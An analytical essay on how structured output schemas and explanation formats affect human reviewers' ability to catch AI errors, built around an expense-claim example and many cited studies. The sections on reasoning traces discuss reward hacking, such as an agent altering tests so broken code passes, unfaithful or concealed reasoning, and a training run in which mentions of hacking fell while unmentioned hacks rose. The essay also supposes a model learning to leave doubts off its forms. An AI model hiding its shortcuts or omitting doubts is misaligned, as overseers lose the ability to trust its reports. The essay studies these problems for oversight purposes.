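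It is unclear why colour did no visible harm in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. The colours traced quantities from step to step and did not mark evidence for the answer. The students also had no time limit, and after a few problems many of them must have noticed that nearly every solution was wrong.

*Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019) found that highlighting cut decision time by 44% in demanding reading tasks, while the typical worker got 67% right with or without it. Many workers gave up immediately on the longer pages, particularly without highlights. Those who stayed may have been more committed, which could have hidden a benefit of highlighting.

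### A schema written for the reader

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) reports the closest test of an output schema. The model is asked, but not forced, to put each piece of its reasoning between tags that label it as a fact, a question, a goal, a premise, a partial result or the final result. Each step repeats whatever the reader needs to check it, and the tags record which earlier steps it depends on. Software displays the steps separately, and the reader can click on one to highlight the others it relies on.

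The schema did not reduce either model's accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B solved 95.9% of the GSM8K problems with tags and 95.3% with ordinary reasoning, and tags raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 36.7% to 48.7%. The tagged answers were about three times as long.

Eighty online participants then each checked four of the 70-billion-parameter model's answers, two right and two wrong. If they rejected an answer, they explained the mistake and the model tried again.

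| | Tagged steps | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 37 | 43 |
| Correct verdicts | 62% | 68% |
| Participants who recognised at least one error | 13 | 24 |
| Wrong answers corrected, among those participants | 36% | 60% |

The differences in verdicts and corrections were not significant, but both favoured ordinary text. With tags, 35% of participants recognised at least one error, compared with 56% without. Schröppel does not test this difference for significance, but chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in fifteen. The schema may therefore have made errors harder to spot, and there is no sign that it made them easier to spot.

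Schröppel suspects that the length of the tagged answers cancelled out the benefit of the structure. That is plausible, and a shorter version might do better. But the length was part of the design, because a step that a reader can check on its own has to restate its context. For the expense claim, a "working" field of five sentences is probably easier to check than 15 tagged fragments that each repeat the 60-euro limit.

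### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

A reviewer who can't redo the work has to judge the answer by its explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) created this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* by giving high-school graduates problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents per correct verdict. Each of the five groups had 25 participants.

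| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

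The table supports a milder claim than Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Readers of the trace accepted wrong answers about as often as readers who saw no explanation, and accepted more of the right ones. Their verdicts were correct 60.4% of the time, the same as for readers who saw arguments on both sides. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by less than 4 points, while arguments on both sides lowered it by 7 points. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so both differences could easily be chance.

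Still, arguments on both sides were the only format that clearly improved the results in both columns, and a schema could request them. The "open_questions" field in the expense schema serves a similar purpose, but the model can leave it empty. If the schema had a required, non-null field for the best argument against the decision, the reviewer would always have an objection to consider, though it might be a weak one.

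In another experiment, explanations helped people catch errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time.

| Help from the model | Right when the model was right | Right when the model was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
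| Its answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Its answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Its answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Its answer and its own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model's explanations helped in both cases and made participants more accurate than the model. Many LSAT questions contain everything needed to check an argument, whereas a physics problem may require a formula the reader has never learned. An explanation probably helps most when the reader can check it against something. Expense claims resemble LSAT questions in this respect because they can be checked against a receipt and a written policy.

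The row on probabilities is relevant to the "confidence" field in the original expense schema. Showing people the model's confidence made them somewhat less likely to follow the model, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve their overall accuracy.

### Checking what an agent did

Agents produce longer records, and their work is harder to check because it depends on websites and files that the reviewer may not open. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 people. Magentic-UI has an agent that operates a web browser, and it shows the agent's plan, a description of every action and a series of screenshots.

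In the first study, employees of a large technology company used the agent for everyday tasks. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The most common cause, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained two.

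The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions. A text with citations linked each claim to a screenshot. A checklist gave the requirements for a correct answer, each ticked or unticked, and then the agent's assumptions, such as that the family would not bring guests. Participants then judged whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Summary | Caught a wrong answer | Accepted a right answer | Seconds per task |
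|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 390 |
| Checklist with assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 |

Participants who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages that judgment, because an agent can visit the right pages in a sensible order and still misread one of them. The checklist drew attention to the result. Participants particularly liked the assumptions it listed, and one praised it for showing what the agent could not find.

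This is some of the best evidence for fixed fields in a review, but it has serious weaknesses. Each design was tested on its own three tasks, so the checklist may have had easier ones. The sample was also small, and the gap between 39% and 65% is the difference between catching 9 and 15 wrong answers out of 23. Finally, the researchers wrote the summaries by hand, so the results show what a reviewer can do with a good list of assumptions. They don't show whether an agent would write such a list, and an agent would leave out any guess it didn't realise it was making, such as the price of a ticket.

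The third study tested an interface that developed the checklist further. Participants found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than before, by 0.85 standard deviations. The estimates are rough because the study had 12 participants, but they match what critics of schemas would predict, that reviewers become faster and more confident without getting better at detecting errors.

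Software could also point reviewers to suspicious steps. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built a tool for reasoning traces that can run to a hundred steps or more. It labels each step by its role and links conclusions to their premises. It also checks facts on the web, tests the logic with a solver, and marks likely errors in red. A mathematics student using it started from a wrong final answer and followed the red links back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it.

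On 13 traces that human annotators had labelled, the tool flagged 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a simple prompt flagged 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were correct. Chen and colleagues chose to accept false flags because a missed error is worse for the user. Whether that choice helps depends on how people react when about seven in ten flags are wrong, which the study doesn't measure. Sixteen people tried the tool and rated it, but none of them did the same task with plain text, and Chen and colleagues did not report how many errors the participants found.

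In practice, many people don't read an agent's record closely in any format. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 software developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb. It also cites a comparison of oversight strategies for agents that operate computers, where the choice of strategy had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on how well users corrected them. If that holds generally, the choice of which actions need a person's approval may matter more than the layout of the approval screen.

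### Whether people prefer the formats that help them

The formats people preferred were also the most helpful in some of these experiments but not in others. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the graph received the highest satisfaction ratings and had the best results. On the LSAT questions, participants rated the model's explanations most favourably, and those explanations helped most. The agent users liked the checklist summary best and caught the most errors with it.

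Lim and colleagues report the opposite: participants preferred plans and smaller questions, although step-by-step text served them better. The preference was slight, with 13 votes for plans and 11 each for smaller questions and step-by-step text. Participants also named smaller questions as the best layout for locating errors and for critical evaluation. Lim and colleagues treat this as a misjudgment because that layout had the most false alarms, but its readers located 90.5% of the errors, so the choice was partly right. The votes for plans are harder to defend, since readers of plans located little more than half of the errors.

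The mismatch is clearer in the other studies. Schröppel's participants rated the tagged steps significantly more useful and easier to use than ordinary text, both by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, but were no better at judging answers. In the study by Palod and colleagues, readers rated the one-sided argument helpful most often and were most likely to accept wrong answers after reading it. When readers found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 36% of answers and judged 67% correctly. A trace may seem unhelpful because the model's reasoning was confused, so a reader's irritation can be a useful warning that a tidier format would remove.

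The expense company therefore can't use a satisfaction survey to find out whether its form works. It could plant some claims with known errors in the queue and count how many its employees catch and how many correct claims they reject.

### Experts, long tasks and concealed errors

None of the experiments on reasoning formats used professional reviewers working in their own field. The closest is a study in which radiologists in Aachen checked templates that an AI had filled in, but it did not report how often they caught the AI's mistakes. In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants who said they immediately knew the answer to a problem gave correct verdicts 80% of the time when shown the answer alone and 62% when shown arguments on both sides. These groups were small, but the difference hints that arguments may only distract experts who can check an answer directly.

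The tasks were also short. Solutions in the study by Lim and colleagues averaged about four steps, and most of the models were at least a year old. Current models seldom fail on grade-school arithmetic, and agents now do work that takes hours. Someone reviewing that work has to check thousands of lines that contain perhaps a single error, while most participants in these experiments checked a handful of answers, at least half of them wrong. People who expect errors probably look harder for them, so the detection rates may be higher than reviewers would achieve when only 2 claims in 100 are wrong.

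Finally, participants in these experiments never checked the work of a model that had an incentive to hide its errors. Researchers either inserted an error into a correct solution or used a model's ordinary mistakes. An inserted error is often inconsistent with the lines around it, which is why a careful reader of step-by-step text can find it. A model that had learned to get its answers approved could write consistent steps that lead to a wrong conclusion, or leave out the reasoning that would expose the error. Plain text might then lose its advantage, and the model would have little incentive to write strong arguments in a field that asks for the case against its answer.

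## How a correctly completed form can hide a problem

In most of the experiments on reviewers, the error was in the text, so a careful reader could find it. But a valid, complete form can still hide a problem if it omits the fact that would reveal it. Reviewers then need something else to compare the form with, and the right comparison depends on how the fact went missing.

### Fields that have to contain something

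Suppose an employee claims 84 euros and attaches a photo of the receipt too blurred to read. Even the improved expense schema requires a number in the "amount" field, and the only number available is the one the employee typed, so the model enters 84.00. A reviewer who assumes the amount comes from the receipt will think the receipt matches the claim. The only hint would be a null "evidence" field, which that schema allows.

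A closed list can hide uncertainty in a similar way. Suppose the schema allows only "approve" and "reject", and the model gives these probabilities for two claims:

| | "approve" | "reject" | Other words, such as "unclear" | Z | "approve" after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable receipt | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Unreadable receipt | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.75 |

The model approves both claims three times out of four, and neither record shows that, without the mask, it would usually have declined to decide the second. The two claims differ in Z, the total probability the model gives the allowed words before the mask is applied. The software calculates Z to apply the mask, so a company that runs its own model could save the value and send claims with a low Z to a person. Z would be a noisy signal, because it is also low when the model would have written "Approve" with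 a capital letter. And if the prompt names the two options, the model may choose between them even without the mask, and Z would then be high.

Forced guesses can look like progress on a test. SmolLM3-3B, the smallest open model that Lee and colleagues tested, got 22.9% of the four-choice science questions right in free-form text, which is worse than guessing. Asking for JSON hardly changed the score, but enforcing it raised it to 28.0%, or about ten more right answers out of 198. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to the constraint, which limits the output to valid answers without requiring better reasoning. A guess can only help on a test, where a missing answer earns no marks, but in an expense queue it can do more harm than a blank because someone may act on it.

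An invented value can pass an arithmetic check. Lijin, in *Structured Outputs Create False Confidence*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a receipt for bananas sold by weight, 0.46 units at 69 cents, which came to 32 cents. With an enforced schema, the model recorded a quantity of 1 at a price of 32 cents. The item still matches the total, so a program that adds up the items would accept the record. Only someone who looked at the receipt would find the mistake. When Lijin asked for an explanation followed by JSON, without an enforced schema, the model returned the correct quantity and price.

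The evidence here is a single receipt, and Lijin's company offers a competing tool that parses free-form answers. The schema accepted fractions, so the decoder did not block the right quantity. Only the free-form prompt asked the model to explain its reasoning. The decoder would cause an error if the field allowed only whole numbers. As Lijin points out, a model about to write 51.7 would then have to stop at 51, although 52 is closer.

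Lijin also asks what a model should do when it is given a photograph of an elephant and a schema for receipts, which has no field for saying that the image is not a receipt. The developer can add an option for errors, but then has to decide what counts as one. If the model can read seven of eight items, it could return the seven, return all eight with a gap, or reject the receipt. Lijin believes that the more text a prompt contains about errors, the more often the model will report one, but gives no measurements.

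People may misuse an option like "N/A" too. New York State asks emergency departments to record whether each admitted patient has a job and, if so, how the patient commutes. Guilherme, Iyeke and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningless Use*, expected clinicians to enter "N/A" far more often than registration staff, because the question has little to do with emergency care. A reviewer who sees only the form can't tell an "N/A" entered to save time from one that is true. A schema can offer separate values for "not on the receipt", "unreadable" and "not checked", but the model may still choose the wrong one.

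The expense company can measure how often its model invents values by blanking out the date or total on some receipts and counting how many records still contain a value for the missing field. It should also test intact receipts, because a model that returns null whenever a receipt is slightly creased would do well on the first test but be useless in practice.

### Valid text in place of work

A text field meant for an answer accepts almost any text, including a plan to find the answer. When Lee and colleagues enforced XML output on mathematics problems, the grammar required some reasoning and an answer but put almost no limits on the content of either. In one output, GPT-5.4 nano gave "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" as its answer, which a program that checked only the format would have accepted.

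Such placeholders account for the 59-point loss mentioned earlier, which left the model's score at 29.5%. Enforcement also shortened the model's outputs to between 50 and 90 tokens, from between 130 and 200 when the prompt only requested XML or LaTeX.

The XML grammar forbids the "less than" and "greater than" signs inside the text, which could cause trouble in mathematics. But the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and grammar, so neither can explain the collapse by itself. Something about GPT-5.4 nano, perhaps its training, must have contributed.

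The same format had the opposite effect on another model, Nemotron 3 Nano. Its gain on the logic puzzles in XML came from a single prompt configuration, in which its free-form answers had shrunk to a median of 160 tokens. When the format required a place for reasoning, the median rose above 2,000 tokens. A model can therefore respond to a required field by reasoning or by filling the field without reasoning, and the share of valid outputs doesn't show which it did.

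On the expense claim, a stand-in might look like this:

```json
{
  "working": "Compare the claim with the applicable limit and check the receipt.",
  "amount": 84.00,
  "rule": "4.2",
  "evidence": "See attached receipt",
  "open_questions": null,
  "decision": "approve"
}
```

A reviewer who checks only that every field has an entry, without reading the "working" field, will miss that it contains an instruction instead of a result. Software could flag some of these records, for instance when the working omits both the limit and the number of diners, or when the same sentence appears in hundreds of claims. A short entry is a weaker sign of a problem, because a simple claim needs only a short explanation.

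A stricter field would make the problem harder to see. If the mathematics grammar had accepted only numbers as answers, GPT-5.4 nano would have had to write a number instead of its placeholder. If it had skipped the calculation, that number would have been a guess that looked like any other answer. Developers who tighten a field to get rid of placeholders should check whether accuracy rises along with validity.

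### Ticks for work that nobody did

Anyone reading the form can at least see a placeholder, but a tick looks the same whether or not someone did the work. Researchers have to watch the work being done to find out how often ticks are false.

Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, compared the electronic notes of nine emergency doctors in training with what happened in 180 patient encounters, which twelve observers followed. They checked the review of systems, which lists the symptoms a doctor asked about, grouped by part of the body, and the physical examination. Observation, partly from audio recordings, corroborated 38.5% of the symptom groups in the notes and 53.2% of the body systems listed as examined.

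Some of the uncorroborated entries may be true. An observer can easily miss a doctor glancing at a patient's skin. This is less likely to explain the figure for symptoms, because doctors have to ask about those aloud, but a doctor might have copied what the patient had told a nurse. Berdahl and colleagues conclude only that some notes may not accurately represent what the doctors did, and nine trainees are too few to estimate how common this is. Still, the observations did not support about half of the entries, and a colleague who read only the notes could not have identified those entries.

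Such entries can be accidental. If a doctor forgets to change a default in a prefilled radiology template, the default stays in the report as if the doctor had entered it.

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has checks for the team to make before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the surgeons leave the operating room. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, a study of gynaecological operations, found the form in 93% of patients' charts, but only 22% were fully filled in. It cites an Australian study in which teams used the checklist at the start of 99% of operations but at the end of only 2%. Teams may skip the last set of checks because no particular event prompts it.

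These figures show that staff left forms unfinished, not that they ticked boxes falsely, and a reader can see what is missing from an unfinished form. A manager would report 93% if they counted all forms, but 22% if they counted only complete ones. If the manager then insisted on complete forms, staff could comply by doing the checks or by ticking the boxes without doing them, and the forms would look the same either way.

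A completed checklist can still be informative. The gynaecological study also cites van Klei and colleagues, who found that the odds of dying around the time of surgery were 56% lower when the team had completed the checklist. The odds were not significantly lower when the checklist was incomplete. But a team trying to save a dying patient has little time for paperwork, so some of this difference may be due to how sick the patients were rather than to the checklist.

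Colorado hospitals reported that using the surgical safety checklist was standard practice, but a statewide survey suggested that its use was inconsistent. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) therefore asked trained staff in ten hospitals to observe the checklist procedure 854 times and record each item. The researchers found that compliance fell short and differed between surgical specialties.

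A language model can also tick a box falsely, even without being tired or in a hurry, because "true" may be the most likely value for the field. Suppose the company adds a field for whether the model has searched earlier claims for a duplicate. The search requires a tool call, which the software logs, so the company can compare the field with the log. It could also have the software fill in the field from the log instead of asking the model.

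The log records only the model's interactions with other programs, so it can show that the model opened the travel policy but not whether the model considered the hospitality rule.

### Reasons that stay outside the form

When a decision depends on reasoning rather than on an action, the reasoning trace is the obvious place to look for problems. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025) tested whether reading the trace helps detect reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a coding agent might change a test so that broken code passes. A model that read the agent's trace detected such hacking much better than one that saw only the agent's actions and outputs. A reviewer who receives only a completed form is in much the same position as the second model.

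A trace is useful only if people can read it and if it contains the relevant steps. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measure these two qualities separately, each on a scale from 0 to 4. Legibility is how well the person who asked the question can follow the text unaided. Coverage is how much of the necessary reasoning the text contains, with a 4 if that person could reach the same answer without working out any missing step. Their examples use a right triangle with short sides of 3 and 4:

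| Trace for an English question | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names the Pythagorean theorem and shows each step | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the same reasoning in German | 0 | 4 |
| States only that the square root of 25 is 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro graded five models from 2025 on hard questions, and they averaged at least 97% of the maximum score for legibility and 95% for coverage. But some of Qwen3 235B's traces seemed to contain a hidden guess at a crucial step.

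Emmons and colleagues designed these measures for traces, but they also help describe what a form leaves out. The first JSON answer to the dinner claim gave the limit of 60 euros per person and the number of diners, two, and approved 84 euros. It is perfectly legible, but the reader has to work out that the total limit is 120 euros, so its coverage might be a 3. With the "working" field in the improved schema, coverage would be a 4.

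Even a score of 4 on both measures doesn't show that the text gives the real reasons for the decision. Emmons and colleagues say they do not measure faithfulness, or whether the text matches the process that produced the answer. They also score only traces that led to correct answers, although a reviewer cares most about the wrong ones.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a trace can be unfaithful:

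- **Justification after the fact.** The model has in effect settled on an answer and then produces plausible reasons for it.
- **Scaffolding.** The model needs to write the tokens in order to compute the answer, but the words do not reflect that computation.
- **Hidden content.** The choice or order of words carries information that an ordinary reader can't see.

When the model fills in a field after its trace, it selects what to repeat, which adds another opportunity for omission. The field can leave out the deciding reason even if everything in it is true. For example, the model could approve the dinner mainly because the claimant is the finance director, but correctly cite only rule 4.2 and the two covers.

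A reviewer who sees that claim alone can't notice the omission, but the company can test for it. One of the tests that Davies and Bearman describe checks whether the text acknowledges a factor that demonstrably changed the answer. The company could prepare two versions of 200 claims that differ only in the claimant's job title. If the model approves 120 when the claimant is an ordinary employee and 150 when the claimant is the finance director, the title changed about 30 decisions, apart from random variation. If the title never appears in the "working" field, the deciding reason is missing from about 30 claims.

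Reasoning traces also became harder to rely on in 2026. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its trace, and the model can do many more tasks without written reasoning. Google said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models but still described its traces as legible and informative.

A related concern is whether a model can deliberately change what it writes in its trace. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra substantially better at this than its predecessors. Google found Gemini 4 Argon no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting for trace length. That is only slightly reassuring, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had unusually strong control over its trace (Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Davies and Bearman add that a model that can control its trace may not use that ability to hide anything.

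The expense company may not be able to read the full trace. Developers have reason to withhold it because competitors could use it to train their own models, and Davies and Bearman recommend giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as evaluators and accredited researchers. Most reviewers may see only the form or a summary.

### When training puts pressure on written reasoning

In October 2026, Google published an example of reasoning that disappeared from the record while the behaviour continued. It belongs to the safety work that Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present. Google analysed an existing small training run, separate from any production model, to estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, gives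 these results:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of terms related to hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% refers to terms, not the number of shortcuts. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and assume the 26% rise means it took 126 by the end. The number it didn't mention would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model probably also discussed each shortcut more briefly. Someone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased.

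In a comparable run, the training process had no access to the model's reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the fall in the other run, although this compares only two runs, at least one of them small. At the end of that other run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so the trace had become less reliable but was still of some use.

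The pressure in this run came from training, which changes the model itself. A schema only restricts individual outputs, so the run is not evidence that adding one makes a model hide anything. The run does show that when training acts on a record, the record can become cleaner while the behaviour gets worse.

A schema could come under the same pressure if the company trained its model on reviewers' verdicts. Every entry under "open_questions" makes work for someone, so reviewers may prefer claims without one. A model trained on those preferences could learn to leave the field null and still approve the same claims. Reviewers would then see fewer doubts and might trust the form more, as some auditors became more lenient when they saw complete disclosure checklists. For the same reason, Emmons and colleagues advise developers not to train models on legibility and coverage scores.

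Google detected the unmentioned hacks because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. The expense company could similarly have someone recheck a random sample of approved claims from the original receipts, without seeing the form. If fewer claims list open questions but the error rate rises among claims that list none, the model is probably leaving out doubts it used to report.

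## Weighing the model's extra errors against the errors reviewers catch

A schema that makes a model less accurate can still leave fewer mistakes in the end if it helps reviewers catch more of them. In the simplest case, the result depends on two numbers:

```
share of outputs wrong after review = (1 − accuracy) × (1 − detection rate)
```

Suppose the expense company processes 1,000 claims. The figures for the company here and below are illustrative, not measured.

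| Format | Accuracy | Errors before review | Detection rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form prose | 90% | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Schema | 86% | 140 | 70% | 42 |
| Schema | 86% | 140 | 60% | 56 |

The schema breaks even when 140 × (1 − detection rate) equals 50, which requires a detection rate of about 64%.

The share of errors reviewers must catch to offset a schema's extra errors depends on the proportional increase in errors, so the same drop in accuracy is harder to offset when the model is more accurate. Suppose reviewers catch half the errors in prose. To let through no more errors with the schema, they must catch 55% if accuracy drops from 60% to 56%, and 72% if it drops from 95% to 91%.

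Lee and colleagues' results for mathematics imply that the share of errors reviewers must catch in enforced JSON depends heavily on the model. Qwen3-8B's error rate nearly doubled, so reviewers who caught half the errors in prose would have to catch 75% in JSON to leave no more errors than before. Claude Haiku 4.5 made fewer errors in JSON, so the same reviewers would need to catch only 21%. A schema that lets the model reason first may not reduce accuracy, and then any increase in the share of errors caught would leave fewer errors.

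The company can't use a published detection rate, because those rates vary too much. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, which implies that clinicians removed about 88% of them. But PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians who checked AI-drafted replies to patients missed, on average, two thirds of the erroneous ones.

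The formula also assumes that reviewers correct every error they notice. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on American food-assistance payments, assumes that they correct 80% of them. At that rate, prose would leave 60 errors and the schema with 70% detection would leave about 62, so the schema's advantage would disappear. The model makes more errors with the schema, so the schema relies more on review and loses more when review works badly.

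### Errors the form lists and errors it does not

A single detection rate hides an important difference between errors. Listed errors, such as a wrong amount or a rule that doesn't apply, are those that a field on the form would expose. An error is unlisted if no field would expose it, as when the second diner was a client and the form has no place for guests or open questions.

Assume that reviewers using the form catch 90% of listed errors and 20% of unlisted ones, while readers of prose catch half of either kind. The model is 86% accurate with the schema in both cases below:

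| Errors before review | Listed errors missed | Unlisted errors missed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 listed, 40 unlisted | 10 | 32 | 42 |
| 60 listed, 80 unlisted | 6 | 64 | 70 |

Prose leaves 50 errors, so the form helps in the first case and harms in the second. With the same form and reviewers, the overall detection rate fell from 70% to 50% because the model made different mistakes. The form does better than prose only if at least 89 of the 140 errors are listed.

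Better checking of the existing fields wouldn't be enough in the second case, because 64 unlisted errors would remain even if reviewers caught every listed one. The food-assistance simulation has the same limit, since even perfect detection of the error types the AI can detect doesn't help with the other types. Ordinary review of cases the AI didn't flag finds some of those. The expense company could likewise find some unlisted errors by rechecking a sample of the original receipts. It could also add a field for a fact that reviewers often miss, so that errors about that fact become listed ones. As with audit checklists, though, an employee who knows the form can choose a kind of false claim that it doesn't list.

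### Reviewing time and false alarms

Review time matters as well as the number of remaining errors. Victoria University of Wellington's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (2026) describes how reviewers become a bottleneck when AI raises the volume of work, so a form that is quick to read is appealing. Suppose reviewers need 90 seconds per claim with prose and 60 with the schema, and wrongly question 5% of correct claims in prose and 10% in the schema. Each claim they question takes another 10 minutes, whether or not it contains an error. With the schema, they catch 60% of errors.

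| | Prose | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 1,000 claims | 1,500 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
| Following up real errors | 50 claims, 500 minutes | 84 claims, 840 minutes |
| Following up false alarms | 45 claims, 450 minutes | 86 claims, 860 minutes |
| Total | 2,450 minutes | 2,700 minutes |
| Errors remaining | 50 | 56 |

Output that follows the schema takes a third less time to read, but using the schema takes more time in total and leaves more errors. A company that timed only the reading would miss this. If the company rejected questioned claims without following them up, every false alarm would also become a wrong decision.

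False alarms also help explain why a detection rate rises. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the oversight of AI as a problem of signal detection, a theory that separates the ability to tell right from wrong outputs from the general readiness to object. Its usual measure of that ability is:

```
sensitivity = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

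z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution.
```

In the example, readers given the schema are slightly worse than readers given prose at telling good claims from bad ones (sensitivity is 1.53 with the schema and 1.64 with prose). They catch more errors only because they object more often.

How thoroughly a reviewer should check depends on how much harm an escaped error does. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer was told that looking up a line took 3 minutes and that an escaped error would waste 10 hours. Checking all nine lines took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average when more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong (27 minutes out of 600). One lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, three caught 48% and nine caught all of them. The first lookup was therefore much more useful than any later one. A form that shows a reviewer where an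 error is most likely could make a short check worthwhile, provided the error is listed.

### When no person reads the output

If nobody checks the answers, only accuracy matters, and the schema leaves 140 errors while prose leaves 100. If reviewers skip only some answers, the schema loses part of its advantage. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors left 14.9% of 960 AI-written notes unedited, though they may have read some of these and found them correct. If the expense company's reviewers approved 15% of claims unread, the schema with 70% detection would leave about 57 errors and prose 58, which would remove nearly all of the schema's advantage.

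Software can do part of the review, and fixed fields make this easier. It would have to catch 40 of the schema's 140 errors, or 29%, to match the error count of unchecked prose. Comparing the amount with the receipt might achieve that if many of the errors are wrong amounts, but such checks find only the kinds of errors they were written to find.

Another model can also act as the reviewer, and its detection rate needs measuring just as a person's does. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so the systems' combined output may contain many. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured both detection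 and false alarms for a checker of AI papers. The checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, and people confirmed 83% of its flags in a separate set of 60 papers.

### Testing a schema with planted errors

The company can measure its own detection rate by planting known errors among its claims. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, offers the option of "mystery shopping" exercises, which use deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. The EU's data protection supervisor suggests inserting simulated anomalies into reviewers' work because vigilance declines when errors are rare, and gives airport screening as an example (EDPS, 2025).

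*Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers planted nine major errors in each of three medical papers and sent the papers to reviewers for the *BMJ*. More than 400 people reviewed each paper, and on average they each found about three of the nine errors.

Airports routinely test screeners with planted errors. Software projects an image of a weapon or bomb onto the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices it. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate have to retrain. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report a detection rate of 88% at one European airport. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of these images, they judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners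 recognise some of the images as fakes, 88% is too high an estimate of how often they detect real threats.

For the expense company, the test could have three parts.

The company should measure the model's accuracy separately, because reviewers' catches don't include the errors they miss. It should run the model in both formats on past claims with known answers, and sort the errors into listed and unlisted. Using the same claims for both formats would reduce the number needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 90% to 86%, the company would need about 1,030 claims per format if the two sets were different. It would need about 390 if both formats used the same claims and the model got only 8% of them right in one format and wrong in the other.

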